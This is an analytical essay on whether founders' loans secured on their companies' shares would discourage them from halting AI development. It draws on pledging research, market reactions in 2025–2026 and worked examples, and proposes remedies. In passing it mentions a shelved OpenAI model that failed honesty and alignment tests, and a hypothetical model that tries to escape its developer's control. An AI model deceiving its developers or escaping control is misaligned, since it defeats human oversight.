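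Differences in how owners use the borrowed money may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Pan and Qian (2024), in *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, found that some controlling shareholders in China borrowed to fund the listed company itself. These loans made up 7% of controlling shareholders' pledge transactions in 2003 and 36% in 2017. About 87 cents of each dollar reached the company. These companies often struggled to borrow from banks. Investors welcomed these pledges but not the others. Over the whole period, owners used about 70% of their pledges to finance other investments.

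Pledging became easier in China in May 2013, when authorities let securities companies lend against large shareholders' stock, using standard contracts that reduced the cost. In *Stock pledged loans and market crash risk*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2023) matched 281 companies whose largest shareholder had pledged shares with 281 that had no pledges, and compared them before and after the change. Through 2015 they found no harm to the companies with pledges. On balance, money and other assets flowed from the largest shareholders into the companies. But the owners still chose whether to borrow, so matching may have missed important differences between those who did and those who didn't.

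These benefits probably don't apply to Ellison or Musk. Ellison has used his loans for outside ventures, and the largest loan Musk planned was for buying Twitter. Oracle and Tesla can also raise money more cheaply than a small Chinese company that banks won't lend to.

### The crashes of 2008 and 2018

The harm from pledging is easiest to see when the whole market falls, because many owners then face margin calls for reasons unrelated to their own decisions. Taiwanese share prices fell by about 30% between June and August 2008. Dou and colleagues found that during those months, insiders who had pledged more than 75% of their shares reduced their holdings by about 6% more than other insiders did.

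Some of these insiders may have sold because their companies were in trouble, so Dou and colleagues also compared insiders at the same company. Those who had pledged everything reduced their holdings by about 9 percentage points more than those who had pledged nothing. This comparison accounts well for differences between companies, but not between the insiders themselves. For example, an insider who pledges everything may have less cash than a colleague.

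The effect on share prices is harder to measure. At some companies, an insider who owned at least 5% of the stock had pledged more than 75% of that stake and then sold shares during the crash. Shares in these companies fell 19 percentage points more than shares in other companies. Where an insider had pledged as much but did not sell, the shares did about as well as those of companies without pledges.

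The full 19 points cannot be attributed to forced sales, because larger price falls also lead to more margin calls, as Dou and colleagues acknowledge. At Green Mountain, where the bad news came several days before the forced sale, the sale seems to have had only a small, brief effect.

China had a much larger wave of margin calls in 2018. At the end of that year, more than 95% of its 3,434 listed companies had at least one shareholder with pledged shares. The pledged shares were worth 4.23 trillion yuan (about $600 billion), or 10% of the market. At nearly 500 companies, the largest shareholder had pledged more than 90% of their stake and so had few shares left to offer a lender.

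The mainland market fell 26% in 2018. More than 100 companies reported that their shareholders were having trouble with margin calls, according to Dou and colleagues. Two of these companies, the lighting company Dongguan Kingsun and the textile maker Dohia, suspended trading in their shares. From June, brokers sold pledged shares belonging to insiders at 36 companies. At more than 140 companies on ChiNext, a Shenzhen market for younger companies, insiders pledged more shares.

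Li, Qian and colleagues sorted companies by how much their largest shareholders had pledged at the end of 2016, well before the crash, so pledges made in response to the crash could not affect the comparison. In 2017, when the market rose, companies with high and low pledges had similar returns. In 2018, the heavily pledged group lost 44%, compared with about 28% for companies without pledges.

The difference of 16 percentage points overstates the effect of pledging, because owners tended to pledge more at companies that were less profitable and had more debt. After Li, Qian and colleagues adjusted for industry and other company traits, heavily pledged companies still did worse by about 0.8% a month, or 9.5% a year, so those traits account for roughly 40% of the gap. The researchers could not see exactly when lenders sold shares or how many. Some of the remaining gap may reflect owners taking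 money from their companies, which was also more common where pledges were high.

Forced sales at one company also seemed to affect others. When shares fell at companies whose largest shareholder had pledged more than 95% of their stake, shares in companies whose largest shareholder had pledged 80% to 95% tended to fall soon after. Companies without pledges were almost unaffected. Investors had probably worked out which lenders might sell next and tried to sell before them. The pattern was much weaker in 2017.

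To limit the selling, the Chinese government told brokers to seek official approval before they sold pledged shares. Local governments, brokers and insurers also set up funds that autumn to lend to owners in difficulty or buy some of their shares. These measures make the evidence harder to interpret, because shares in heavily pledged companies might have fallen much further without them. Three Chinese brokers also warned of losses of up to 470 million, 651 million and 971 million yuan for 2018, mainly on loans against pledged shares.

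Pledging also reduced company value during COVID-19 in the Chinese regions that the pandemic hit hardest, according to research cited in *The impact of share-pledging purposes on firm performance and innovation*. Pledges that seem harmless while share prices rise can become costly when prices fall, so several years without trouble are poor evidence that a founder's loan is safe.

### Share repurchases under the threat of a margin call

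A controlling shareholder who fears a margin call can have the company buy back its own stock, which may support the price. *Share pledges and margin call pressure* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that pledging made repurchases more likely when controlling shareholders were at risk of losing control, but found no reliable link when control was not a concern.

*Shares Pledged and Corporate Repurchase* (2013), an earlier version using Taiwanese data, reported that companies with heavy pledges were especially likely to buy back stock after a large fall in its price. Companies often buy after a fall because the shares look cheap, so this timing alone proves little. The better evidence is that companies became less likely to buy back stock when voting restrictions on pledged shares made pledging less attractive. The problem was also smaller at companies with other large shareholders, who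 could presumably object.

Investors seem to recognize when owners are using repurchases to avoid margin calls. Chan and colleagues found that share prices rose less after a repurchase announcement if owners had pledged more shares. A Taiwanese doctoral thesis, *Share Repurchase and Controlling Shareholder's Personal Interest* (2010), found that investors did not react to announcements at all when controlling shareholders had pledged heavily. An announcement may therefore help an owner less than expected, and the company may have to actually buy back shares to raise the price.

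Companies whose insiders have pledged many of their shares often announce buybacks that they don't complete. Chen (2022), in *Insider ownership and share collateral with the incentive for share repurchases*, found that at these companies, larger insider holdings were associated with more buyback announcements but fewer completed purchases. The stock also did worse afterwards. Insiders may have hoped that the announcement alone would support the price until the danger of forced sales had passed.

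Repurchases may also help other shareholders if they prevent a forced sale that would have hurt everyone. Chou, Wang and Yang (2021) found that investors in Taiwan put a lower value on cash held by companies with pledged shares, presumably because they expected insiders to misuse it. But investors valued the cash more if the company spent it on repurchases rather than other payments to shareholders, perhaps because repurchases made a price crash less likely.

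At least one US case is similar. Jerry Moyes, the founder of the trucking company Swift Transportation, had pledged about a quarter of its shares. Swift's stock fell by 52% in 2015, and the company announced repurchases of $100 million that November and $200 million the following January. Dou and colleagues attribute the repurchases to pressure from Moyes's lenders, but they rely on an account from the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers.

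A technology founder might want the company to buy back shares after announcing a halt to AI development. The company might have the cash because it had stopped expensive training runs, but its board would be less sure of future revenue. As at SoftBank in 2020, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the board was acting for all shareholders or mainly for the founder.

### Hidden bad news and managed profits

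An owner can also support the share price by hiding bad news or making profits look better. A study of 3,401 Chinese companies from 2003 to 2020 found that misconduct was more likely when controlling shareholders had pledged shares, according to *Share pledging is linked to higher corporate misconduct in China, study finds* (HR Law Canada, 2024), an article by one of the researchers. One example in the article is Jia Yueting, the founder of the Chinese internet company Leshi, who had pledged 97% of his Leshi shares to fund the carmaker Faraday Future. Regulators fined Jia and Leshi $73.6 million for financial fraud between 2007 and 2016.

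Selection is a serious concern because owners who take large personal risks may also be more willing to break rules. Records of misconduct also tend to omit what regulators miss. If a crash in a heavily pledged stock prompts an investigation, pledging could appear to cause fraud that it only helped expose.

Most ways of improving reported profits are legal. Li, Liu and Scott cite research showing that Chinese companies with pledged shares smooth their earnings more than others do, for example by holding back some of a good year's profit to report in a bad one. Smoothing could delay bad news without outright lies, and the owner would need much less help from subordinates than Ebbers did at WorldCom.

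A company can also raise its reported profit by changing its operations rather than its accounting. Cutting research, for instance, raises this year's profit because most research costs count as expenses immediately. Han and Wang studied Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2020 in *Research on the Influence of Equity Pledge of Controlling Shareholders* and concluded that managing profit this way explains part of the link between pledging and lower innovation. But owners choose pledges, profit targets and research budgets together, so it is hard to tell which came first.

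Researchers often treat sudden price crashes as indirect evidence that a company hid bad news, because hidden bad news tends to come out all at once. Dou and colleagues found that Taiwanese companies where an insider with a large stake had pledged much of it had somewhat worse losses on their worst trading days in the following year. Forced sales could explain this even if the companies had disclosed everything promptly.

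### Lower research spending

Owners with pledged shares also seem to invest less. Dou and colleagues compared each Taiwanese company that had a controlling shareholder with itself over time. When that shareholder had pledged more than 75% of their stake, the company's research spending was lower by 0.13% of its assets, or about 7% of the wider sample's average of 1.9%. Capital spending was lower by 1.4% of assets, nearly half the average, but that estimate is less certain. These companies also operated in more industries, as one might expect if the owner wanted to avoid a sudden fall in the share price.

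Dou and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. For example, as a company matures, it may spend less on research while banks become more willing to lend against its stock. They found similar results at younger and older companies, which makes this explanation less likely. But they could not use the 2011 law to test it, because research and investment plans change too slowly.

Pang and Wang (2020), in *Stock pledge, risk of losing control and corporate innovation*, also found that companies whose controlling shareholders had pledged shares later produced less innovation, and of lower quality. Larger pledges were associated with larger declines. Researchers usually measure innovation by patents, which are a slow and imperfect guide to how much research a company is doing.

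A founder with pledged shares might approve fewer very expensive training runs, since a failed one could hurt the stock. Investors sometimes prefer restraint too, as they did when they worried about the cost of Oracle's data centers. But pledged shares would not necessarily make a founder more willing to slow down AI development overall.

A halt would be very different from a 7% cut in research spending. The owners in these studies seem to have been avoiding projects that might lower the share price, or raising profits to support it. An announced halt would probably lower the price immediately. The same loan could therefore lead a founder to spend less on AI and to refuse to announce a halt. A founder who did want to slow down would be safer doing so quietly, by postponing projects or cutting their budgets. Investors might then see only lower costs, but competitors and regulators would not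 know that the company had slowed down, so competitors would have less reason to do the same.

### How far the findings apply to US technology founders

Loans against shares work in much the same way in Taiwan and the United States. Taiwanese lenders, like many US lenders, usually have a claim on the borrower's other assets, so a borrower who hands over the shares still owes any remaining debt. Dou and colleagues define a controlling shareholder as a company's largest shareholder, if that person owns at least 20% of it, or at least 10% and has a role in running it. Ellison, Musk and Son would all qualify, Musk with about 11% of Tesla and the chief executive's job.

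However, their pledges are smaller than those that did the most damage. None of the three is known to have pledged more than about half of his stake, whereas the Taiwanese tests for forced selling and lower research spending covered owners who had pledged more than 75%. But a founder could reach that level quickly after announcing a halt. If Ellison had to double his pledged shares to satisfy his lenders, he would have pledged 71% of his stake.

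The median company in the Taiwanese study was also small, with assets of about NT$5.5 billion, or less than $200 million. A lender selling 5% of a company that size may find few buyers. Oracle and Tesla shares trade in far larger amounts every day, so a forced sale would probably lower their prices by a smaller percentage. But a crash in AI shares would leave fewer buyers.

US founders would probably get less help from the state than Chinese owners did in 2018. The US government could decide that an AI crash threatened its banks and support the market, but a founder planning a halt could hardly count on that. Slower disclosure in the US would also make it harder for investors to notice trouble early.

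Shen and Zhang (2025) argue in *Share Pledging of Insiders and Corporate Debt Contracting* that pledging can also raise a company's own borrowing costs. Puleo and colleagues, however, found that bondholders charged less to US companies with pledged shares. If Shen and Zhang's argument holds for companies like Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers, a founder's loans could make it harder for the company to refinance its debts after a halt.

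The evidence that pledging makes executives cautious is also weaker in the US than in Asia. Fabisik found no sign that chief executives with pledged shares cut research or investment during industry downturns. Many of them were hired managers with modest loans, who had less control to lose than the owners of a Taiwanese family company. Ellison, Musk and Son are closer to those owners in how much control they have, but they have much more wealth outside their pledged shares.

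Another limit of the crash studies is that owners in 2008 and 2018 were reacting to a fall they had not caused. A founder considering a halt could anticipate the fall and repay some of the debt or renegotiate the loan before announcing the halt. The Asian evidence on forced sales may therefore exaggerate the risk to a founder who has time to prepare. It is a better guide to what might happen if another company announced a halt without warning.

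## How far a development halt could push a founder towards a forced sale

The argument that pledged shares would deter a halt to AI development has four steps. A halt lowers the company's share price. The lower price brings the founder's loans closer to a margin call. The founder foresees this, and so delays the halt or decides against it. Any of these steps could fail. The price might hardly move, the debt might be small, or the founder might fear the technology more than a margin call. At several important companies, the person with the loans does not decide whether to halt.

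A halt could lower the value of a founder's shares, as it would every other shareholder's, and the shares may recover later. If the price falls below the trigger price and the founder has nothing left to pledge, the founder is also forced to sell. Only the extra loss from that sale is due to the loans, and it can include tax, a poor selling price, a missed recovery and fewer votes.

### Three founders facing the same fall

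Alice, Ben and Carla are invented founders who each own 100 million shares in their own company. Each company's shares trade at $100 and fall 30% after it announces a halt. Alice has no loans. Ben owes $1 billion against half his shares, and Carla owes $4 billion against all of hers. Ben's and Carla's lenders can make a margin call if the loan-to-value ratio reaches 50%.

| | Alice | Ben | Carla |
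|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | none | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Pledged shares | none | 50 million | 100 million |
| Trigger price | none | $40 | $80 |
| Loan-to-value ratio at $70 | none | 29% | 57% |
| Ordinary loss at $70 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Extra loss if the price stays at $70 | none | none | $0.6 billion |
| Extra loss if the price returns to $100 | none | none | $1.4 billion |

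To bring her ratio back to 40%, Carla has to sell 28.6 million shares for $2 billion. If the shares cost her almost nothing, she owes about $480 million in federal tax. If the selling lowers the average price she gets by 5%, she loses roughly another $100 million. Together these make up the $0.6 billion in the table, only a fifth of her ordinary loss.

The loan matters much more if the halt is temporary. If a founder announced a six-month halt and the price then returned to $100, Alice and Ben would have lost nothing. Carla would be $1.4 billion poorer, including a missed gain of about $860 million on the shares she sold, and would have 29% fewer votes. If the price instead fell further, to $60, the early sale would have spared her a loss of about $290 million, halving her extra cost.

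Debt also makes the ordinary loss more painful. Carla's stake was worth $6 billion after subtracting her debt, so a $3 billion loss takes half of it. The same loss takes 30% of Alice's stake and 33% of Ben's. Carla might be more cautious than Alice for this reason, even if her bank promised never to make a margin call.

Carla would not know beforehand how far the price would fall. If she thought it had an even chance of falling below $80 before recovering, the loan would add about $0.7 billion to the expected cost of a temporary halt. She might postpone the halt until she had repaid some of the debt. This would be sensible from her bank's point of view, but a delay of several months could matter a great deal if her company were training a dangerous model.

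### How share prices have reacted to AI news

No large listed AI company has announced a development halt, so any estimate of how far its share price would fall has to come from less drastic news. Oracle is a useful test because its revenue depends on AI developers and Ellison has pledged so many of its shares. The table compares Oracle's share price after each piece of news with the last price before it. For the OpenAI report, the comparison starts from the close on September 28.

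| News | Oracle's first-day move | Move after about a month |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek shock, January 27, 2025 | down 14% | down about 10% |
| Higher spending on data centers, December 11, 2025 | down 11% | down 11% |
| AI executives call for a slowdown, September 14, 2026 | down as much as 4.5% | down about 8% |
| OpenAI shelves a model, reported September 28, 2026 | up 4% the next day | down 1% after three weeks |

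DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said it had cost far less to train. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips and data centers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell 17% in a day and lost almost $600 billion in market value. By February 26 it had regained about half of that loss, but it fell again the next day after its quarterly results, to about 16% below its price before the shock. A halt would similarly threaten demand for chips, but it would also delay new products at the companies that buy them, for which cheaper training was good news.

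Oracle's shares closed at about $199 after the 11% fall that Bloomberg reported in December 2025. Four weeks later, on January 9, they closed at $198.52, according to the price-tracking site Stock Alarm. In between, they had fallen below $180, and a lender can make a margin call during such a drop even if the price soon recovers.

A long fall in the share price can reduce the value of a founder's collateral more than any single announcement. Monthly prices from StatMuse show that Oracle's shares fell 23% in November 2025 alone and 48% between the end of September and the end of February. They then rose about a third by May before falling to their July low. A founder who announced a halt in September 2025 would have had far more spare collateral than one who announced it the following February.

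### The slowdown calls of September 2026

The closest thing to a halt announcement so far came on the weekend of September 12 and 13, 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Musk did too, according to 凤凰网's *亚洲AI和芯片股周一集体下跌 软银一度暴跌13.2%* (2026), a Chinese report on the market's reaction. On Monday, shares fell as much as 13.2% at SoftBank, 9.8% at the memory chip maker Kioxia, and 5.3% at its Korean competitor SK Hynix.

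American investors favoured companies that buy AI equipment over those that sell it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6% that morning and Nvidia more than 3%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up by between 1.4% and 2%. The market then recovered somewhat. Technology shares closed down 1.67% and the Nasdaq 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

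Even these modest falls had several causes. Oil prices and bond yields were rising, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, and Altman had confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares until 2027. Ellison had also just cancelled his plan to sell Oracle shares. Holloway (2026), in *Oracle Stock Fell as Ellison's $7.5bn Share-Sale U-Turn Backfires*, blamed Oracle's fall on the cancellation and fears about interest rates. But investors usually welcome news that a founder is not selling, so the calls for a slowdown are at least as likely an explanation.

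The later fall in Oracle's share price is also hard to interpret. Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026) valued the 50 million shares at about $7.5 billion, or $150 each. By the morning of October 12, the price was 8% lower, at $137.86, according to Google Finance. But between the two dates investors had also learned of Ellison's larger pledge and of new hacking attacks on Oracle's software.

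Investors were also reacting to a possibility. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies had not announced a moratorium on training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". If share prices reflect the chance of a halt, a rough estimate of the fall after a certain halt is:

full fall = observed fall / increase in the probability of a halt

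Suppose the calls for a slowdown caused the whole 13.2% fall in SoftBank's shares. If the calls made investors think a lasting halt was 20 percentage points more likely, a certain halt would lower the shares by about 66%. If they made it seem 40 points more likely, the fall would be 33%. If other worries caused half of the 13.2% fall, both figures would be half as large. This range is too wide to be a forecast, but a real slowdown could lower the shares by more than the 13% they fell on talk of one.

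### When OpenAI shelved a model

On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company set a very high bar for releasing models to users.

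OpenAI has no daily share price, so investors' reaction has to be inferred from the share prices of companies that depend on it. Oracle is an obvious choice, but news that Ellison had pledged another 67 million shares emerged on September 25, three days before the OpenAI report. wallstreetONLINE's *Ellison verpfändet noch mehr Oracle-Anteile* (2026) covered both the pledge and the hacking attacks more than three hours before the New York market opened on September 28.

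| Date in September 2026 | Oracle's close | Change | What investors had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $139.54 | −3.5% | neither piece of news |
| 25 | $137.10 | −1.7% | the pledge news emerged that day |
| 28 | $132.60 | −3.3% | the pledge before trading began; the OpenAI report during that day |
| 29 | $137.79 | +3.9% | both |

Oracle's share price was already falling before either report, on about twice the usual trading volume, according to Google Finance data for September 24. On September 28 the Nasdaq fell 0.9%, so Oracle did about 2.4 percentage points worse than the market. Even if the OpenAI report caused all of that difference, its effect was small. Oracle regained the whole day's loss on September 29, its first full trading day after the report. Walen (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE:ORCL) Stock Price Up 4%*, noted heavy trading that day too. Unrelated good news could have hidden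 a negative reaction, though probably not a large one.

Other companies' shares show no clearer sign of alarm. Nvidia rose 1.7% on September 28, though its board had just authorized another $150 billion of share repurchases. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) attributed the market's fall to interest rates and oil. Tesla fell almost 4% after postponing the unveiling of a sports car, a larger move than any the OpenAI report seems to have caused in Oracle's shares.

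Three weeks later Oracle's shares were 1% below their September 28 close. By November 13 they had fallen to $125.35, 5% below that close, according to the market data site Equibles, but Oracle had sold $10 billion of new stock in the meantime. We can't learn much about the shelved model from either change.

Investors had good reason to treat OpenAI's decision as a delay. The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models the week before, and a spokesperson said more were coming, as 金融界's *开发者大会前夕生变 OpenAI因安全标准未达标暂不发布GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reported. This is mildly encouraging for safety because it suggests that a company can hold back one dangerous model without crashing its suppliers' shares, but it is poor evidence about a halt to all new models.

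### Why a real halt could have a larger or smaller effect

The fall in a company's value depends heavily on how long a halt lasts. If a halt postpones all of the company's future profits by t years, and investors discount those profits at a rate of r a year, the company's value falls by a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + r)^t. The table uses a rate of 10% and also shows the effect on shareholders if the company's debt equals a third of its value before the halt.

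| Length of the halt | Fall with no company debt | Fall with debt of one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5% | 7% |
| Two years | 17% | 26% |
| Five years | 38% | 57% |
| Ten years | 61% | 92% |

On these assumptions, a six-month halt would not put Carla at risk of a forced sale, but a two-year halt at a company with heavy debt would push the share price below her trigger price. Ben would be safe even after a five-year halt. A halt without an end date could have a large effect immediately, because investors would have to guess how long it would last and might guess badly.

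A halt could also do more than postpone profits. Competitors might take the company's customers, researchers might leave, and suppliers would still expect payment for computers it no longer needed. But the company could keep selling its existing models while spending much less on training. The calculation ignores these effects, so it is more useful for comparing short and long halts than for predicting a price.

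Luria expects a slowdown to hurt Nvidia and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, far more than Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Those three could stop building data centers and keep earning money from the ones they have. Luria compares this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow. The rise in Microsoft's and Alphabet's shares on September 14 fits this argument. A halt might raise the value of shares held by the leaders of these companies, at least at first.

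An industry-wide halt would probably be easier on a developer's shares, and harder on a supplier's, than a halt at that developer alone. If OpenAI alone stopped training larger models, its competitors could catch up, and Oracle might be able to rent them some of the unused computers. The technology analyst Dan Ives argued in September that Meta and other developers could use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to close the gap. If the whole industry halted, OpenAI would keep its position, but Oracle would have nobody to rent the computers to.

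Investors who expect a halt may also sell before it is announced. The announcement should then have less effect on the share price, and a clear end date might even raise it. Neither would help a founder whose lender had already made a margin call when the price fell earlier.

### Which AI leaders could face a forced sale

Several of the leaders who would lose most from a halt can't borrow against their companies' shares. Wise points out that Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft forbid their executives to pledge them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, could lose tens of billions of dollars on paper after an industry-wide halt, so he would have strong financial reasons to oppose one. But no bank could force a sale of his Nvidia shares, because he can't use them to secure a loan.

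| Leader | Power over a halt | Risk of a forced sale of company shares |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and Tesla | can order one at xAI | low on his Tesla shares unless he borrows heavily for taxes |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | can propose one to the board | none if he still owns no OpenAI shares |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | can propose one to the board | depends on any personal loans |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | can halt Microsoft's own models | none, because Microsoft bans pledging |
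| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | can limit chip sales but not order a developer to stop | none, because Nvidia bans pledging |
| Larry Ellison, Oracle | can influence a customer's halt | depends on his undisclosed debt, with a large reserve |
| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank | can influence OpenAI as an investor | depends on his undisclosed debt, with a large reserve |

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That would leave him no OpenAI shares to pledge, though he could still have borrowed against other investments that would lose value in an AI crash. His willingness in September to support a slowdown is consistent with having little wealth tied to OpenAI's share price, but equally consistent with sincere concern about safety.

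Founders of private companies can also pledge their shares, and US law does not require them to disclose this publicly. That changes when the company lists its shares, so Anthropic would have to disclose any pledge by Amodei or another director before selling shares to the public. The disclosure rule also covers Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Jeff Bezos at Amazon, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, because they are directors. It would cover Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, only if Alphabet counted him as one of its named executive officers.

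Of the founders in the table, Ellison and Son probably have the largest loans relative to their pledged shares, but neither runs a leading AI developer. Musk does, and he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown even though Tesla and SpaceX shares make up most of his wealth. He would lose much more by stopping xAI than by voicing support, so his support is weak evidence of what he would do himself.

The forced-sale argument therefore applies most directly to a leader who controls a major AI developer and is close to a margin call. There may be no such leader at present, but one could appear quickly if Musk borrowed tens of billions of dollars to pay taxes, or if a founder borrowed heavily after a company's shares began to trade.

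### Whether a founder could avoid the margin call

The most convincing objection to the argument is that a founder may have a large reserve of unpledged shares. If Carla owned another 100 million unpledged shares, she could bring her ratio back to 40% at a price of $70 by pledging 43 million of them. By pledging more as the price fell, she could avoid a forced sale until it dropped below $40, instead of facing one at $80. Ellison's reserve gives him much the same protection.

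Lenders might also agree to wait, as Icahn's banks did. At $70 each, Carla's shares would be worth $7 billion, against a debt of $4 billion. Her bank would have less reason to compromise because it could sell the shares without losing money. But because they would be worth so much more than the debt, the bank could also safely give her a few months. It would probably want something in return, so waiting might reduce her extra loss without removing it.

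A founder can also prepare, but once they have begun planning a halt, it is too late under insider trading law to adopt a valid plan to sell shares. Even under a plan adopted earlier, the first sale has to wait at least 90 days after adoption.

Pledging more shares can raise legal problems too. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held in Rubin v. United States that pledging stock for a loan counts as an offer or sale under one of the main laws against securities fraud. A founder who added shares to a loan while hiding a planned halt from the bank might therefore face a fraud claim. The founder could tell the bank under a confidentiality agreement, but telling more people would make a leak more likely.

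Repaying a loan with cash is the safest way for a founder to prepare, because it doesn't involve trading shares. But many founders have already spent the money they borrowed.

Preparation also takes time that a founder might not have. If a test showed that a model had tried to escape its developer's control, the founder might have days to decide whether to halt. If a competitor announced a halt without warning, the founder would have no time to prepare. In both cases, the risk of a forced sale would depend on the founder's debt and reserve on that day.

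### If carrying on led to an accident

A serious accident might lower the share price more than a halt would, so a founder with loans could have a financial reason to stop development. This is a good objection if an accident is likely. Suppose continuing development risks an accident that would cut the price from $100 to $20, and a halt would remove that risk. The accident would cost Alice $8 billion, while a halt that left the price at $70 permanently would cost her $3 billion. She would be better off halting if the chance of an accident were above 37.5%.

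Carla would lose the same $8 billion if her lender could claim her other assets, but a halt would cost her more than it would cost Alice. The table shows how likely the accident would have to be for each founder to gain from halting. It includes only changes in the value of their wealth, not profits lost during the halt.

| | Alice | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| The price stays at $70 after a halt | 37.5% | 45% |
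| The price returns to $100 after a temporary halt | just above zero | 18% |

The loan changes Carla's decision only slightly if the fall is permanent. If the halt is temporary, Alice should accept it to avoid even a small risk of an accident, but Carla would lose money by halting unless the risk were at least 18%. A limited-recourse loan would raise that threshold to about 24%, because in an accident she would lose only her $6 billion stake and her bank would bear the remaining $2 billion.

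Founders care about more than money. An accident with a powerful AI system could kill people, and a founder might halt development at a 1% risk of that, whatever the bank did. The founder might also face lawsuits, prosecution or disgrace. But people can persuade themselves that a risk is small when admitting otherwise would cost them money, and a founder with Carla's loans would have more reason than Alice to do this.

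Accidents in other industries have had very different effects on share prices. Boeing's shares fell nearly 7% on September 28, 2026, after it disclosed a software fault that affected landings of its 737 Max aircraft. BP lost more than half its market value in about ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. An AI accident might cause a loss anywhere in this range, or lead governments to restrict the whole industry.

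A founder's own halt would also not prevent an accident at a competitor. If investors then sold their shares in every AI company, the founder's shares would have fallen twice, first because of the halt and then because of the accident. This weakens the financial case for halting alone and strengthens the case for a halt that includes competitors.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

The simplest remedy is to limit how much a founder can borrow. For a founder to withstand a share price fall of f without a margin call, the loan-to-value ratio before the fall should be no higher than T × (1 − f), where T is the trigger ratio. With a trigger ratio of 50%, the limit for a 60% fall is 20%, so Carla would have to halve her debt. With the same trigger ratio, Tesla's 15% limit for directors and officers other than Musk would allow for a 70% fall.

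Companies would need to apply such a limit all the time, because a safe loan can become dangerous after a long fall in the share price, like Oracle's. They should also be wary of exceptions, such as the one that lets Musk borrow without limit for certain taxes. A new limit could lead to forced sales if it applied immediately to founders who already had large loans. Giving them a few years to comply, while banning new borrowing, would avoid most of these sales.

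The bans at Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft are stricter and easier to enforce. They show that very large technology companies can keep their leaders without letting them pledge shares. But a founder who needs cash under a ban has to sell shares and give up votes, and some founders would probably refuse to take their companies public on those terms. A low limit on pledging would provide most of the benefit and reduce these drawbacks.

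Requiring founders to disclose their debts and trigger ratios would let investors work out when a forced sale might happen and judge whether a founder who opposed a halt had a personal reason. But short sellers could try to push the price down to a published trigger price, and other investors might rush to sell before the bank did, as they seem to have done in China in 2018. A company could avoid giving them an exact target by publishing a range, such as "a fall of more than 50% would be needed for a margin call", and giving the exact figure only to its independent directors.

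Lenders could also agree in advance not to make a margin call for six months after a halt. In return, the founder might offer extra collateral or a higher interest rate. The contract would need to define a halt carefully, because a founder whose shares were falling for some other reason might announce a token halt to avoid a margin call. A lender could require the independent directors to confirm that the company had stopped training and had done so for safety reasons.

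A less generous version would calculate the loan-to-value ratio from the average share price over the previous six months. If Carla's shares fell from $100 to $70 and stayed there, the average would take four months to reach her $80 trigger price. That would give her time to sell other assets or end a short halt before the bank could act. The bank would take little risk unless the actual price approached $40, the price at which her shares would be worth no more than her debt. So it might insist on keeping the right to act if the actual price fell to, say, $50.

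Finally, directors without such loans could decide whether to halt. The founder could give them information and advice but would leave before they voted, as directors often do when they have a personal interest in a deal. The board would first have to ask every director about personal loans, including those secured on shares in suppliers and competitors. A director who has not borrowed against Nvidia or Oracle shares might still have borrowed against shares in a private AI company.

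This remedy works only if the founder can't punish the directors for their decision. Musk, for example, has enough votes to replace SpaceX's board. SpaceX could change its rules so that directors who vote for a halt keep their seats for at least a year, but Musk would have to agree to give up that control. Most directors also own shares or options, so they would still lose money like any other shareholder. If the people who decide on safety were paid in cash instead, they wouldn't have that financial interest, but they might care less about the company's survival.
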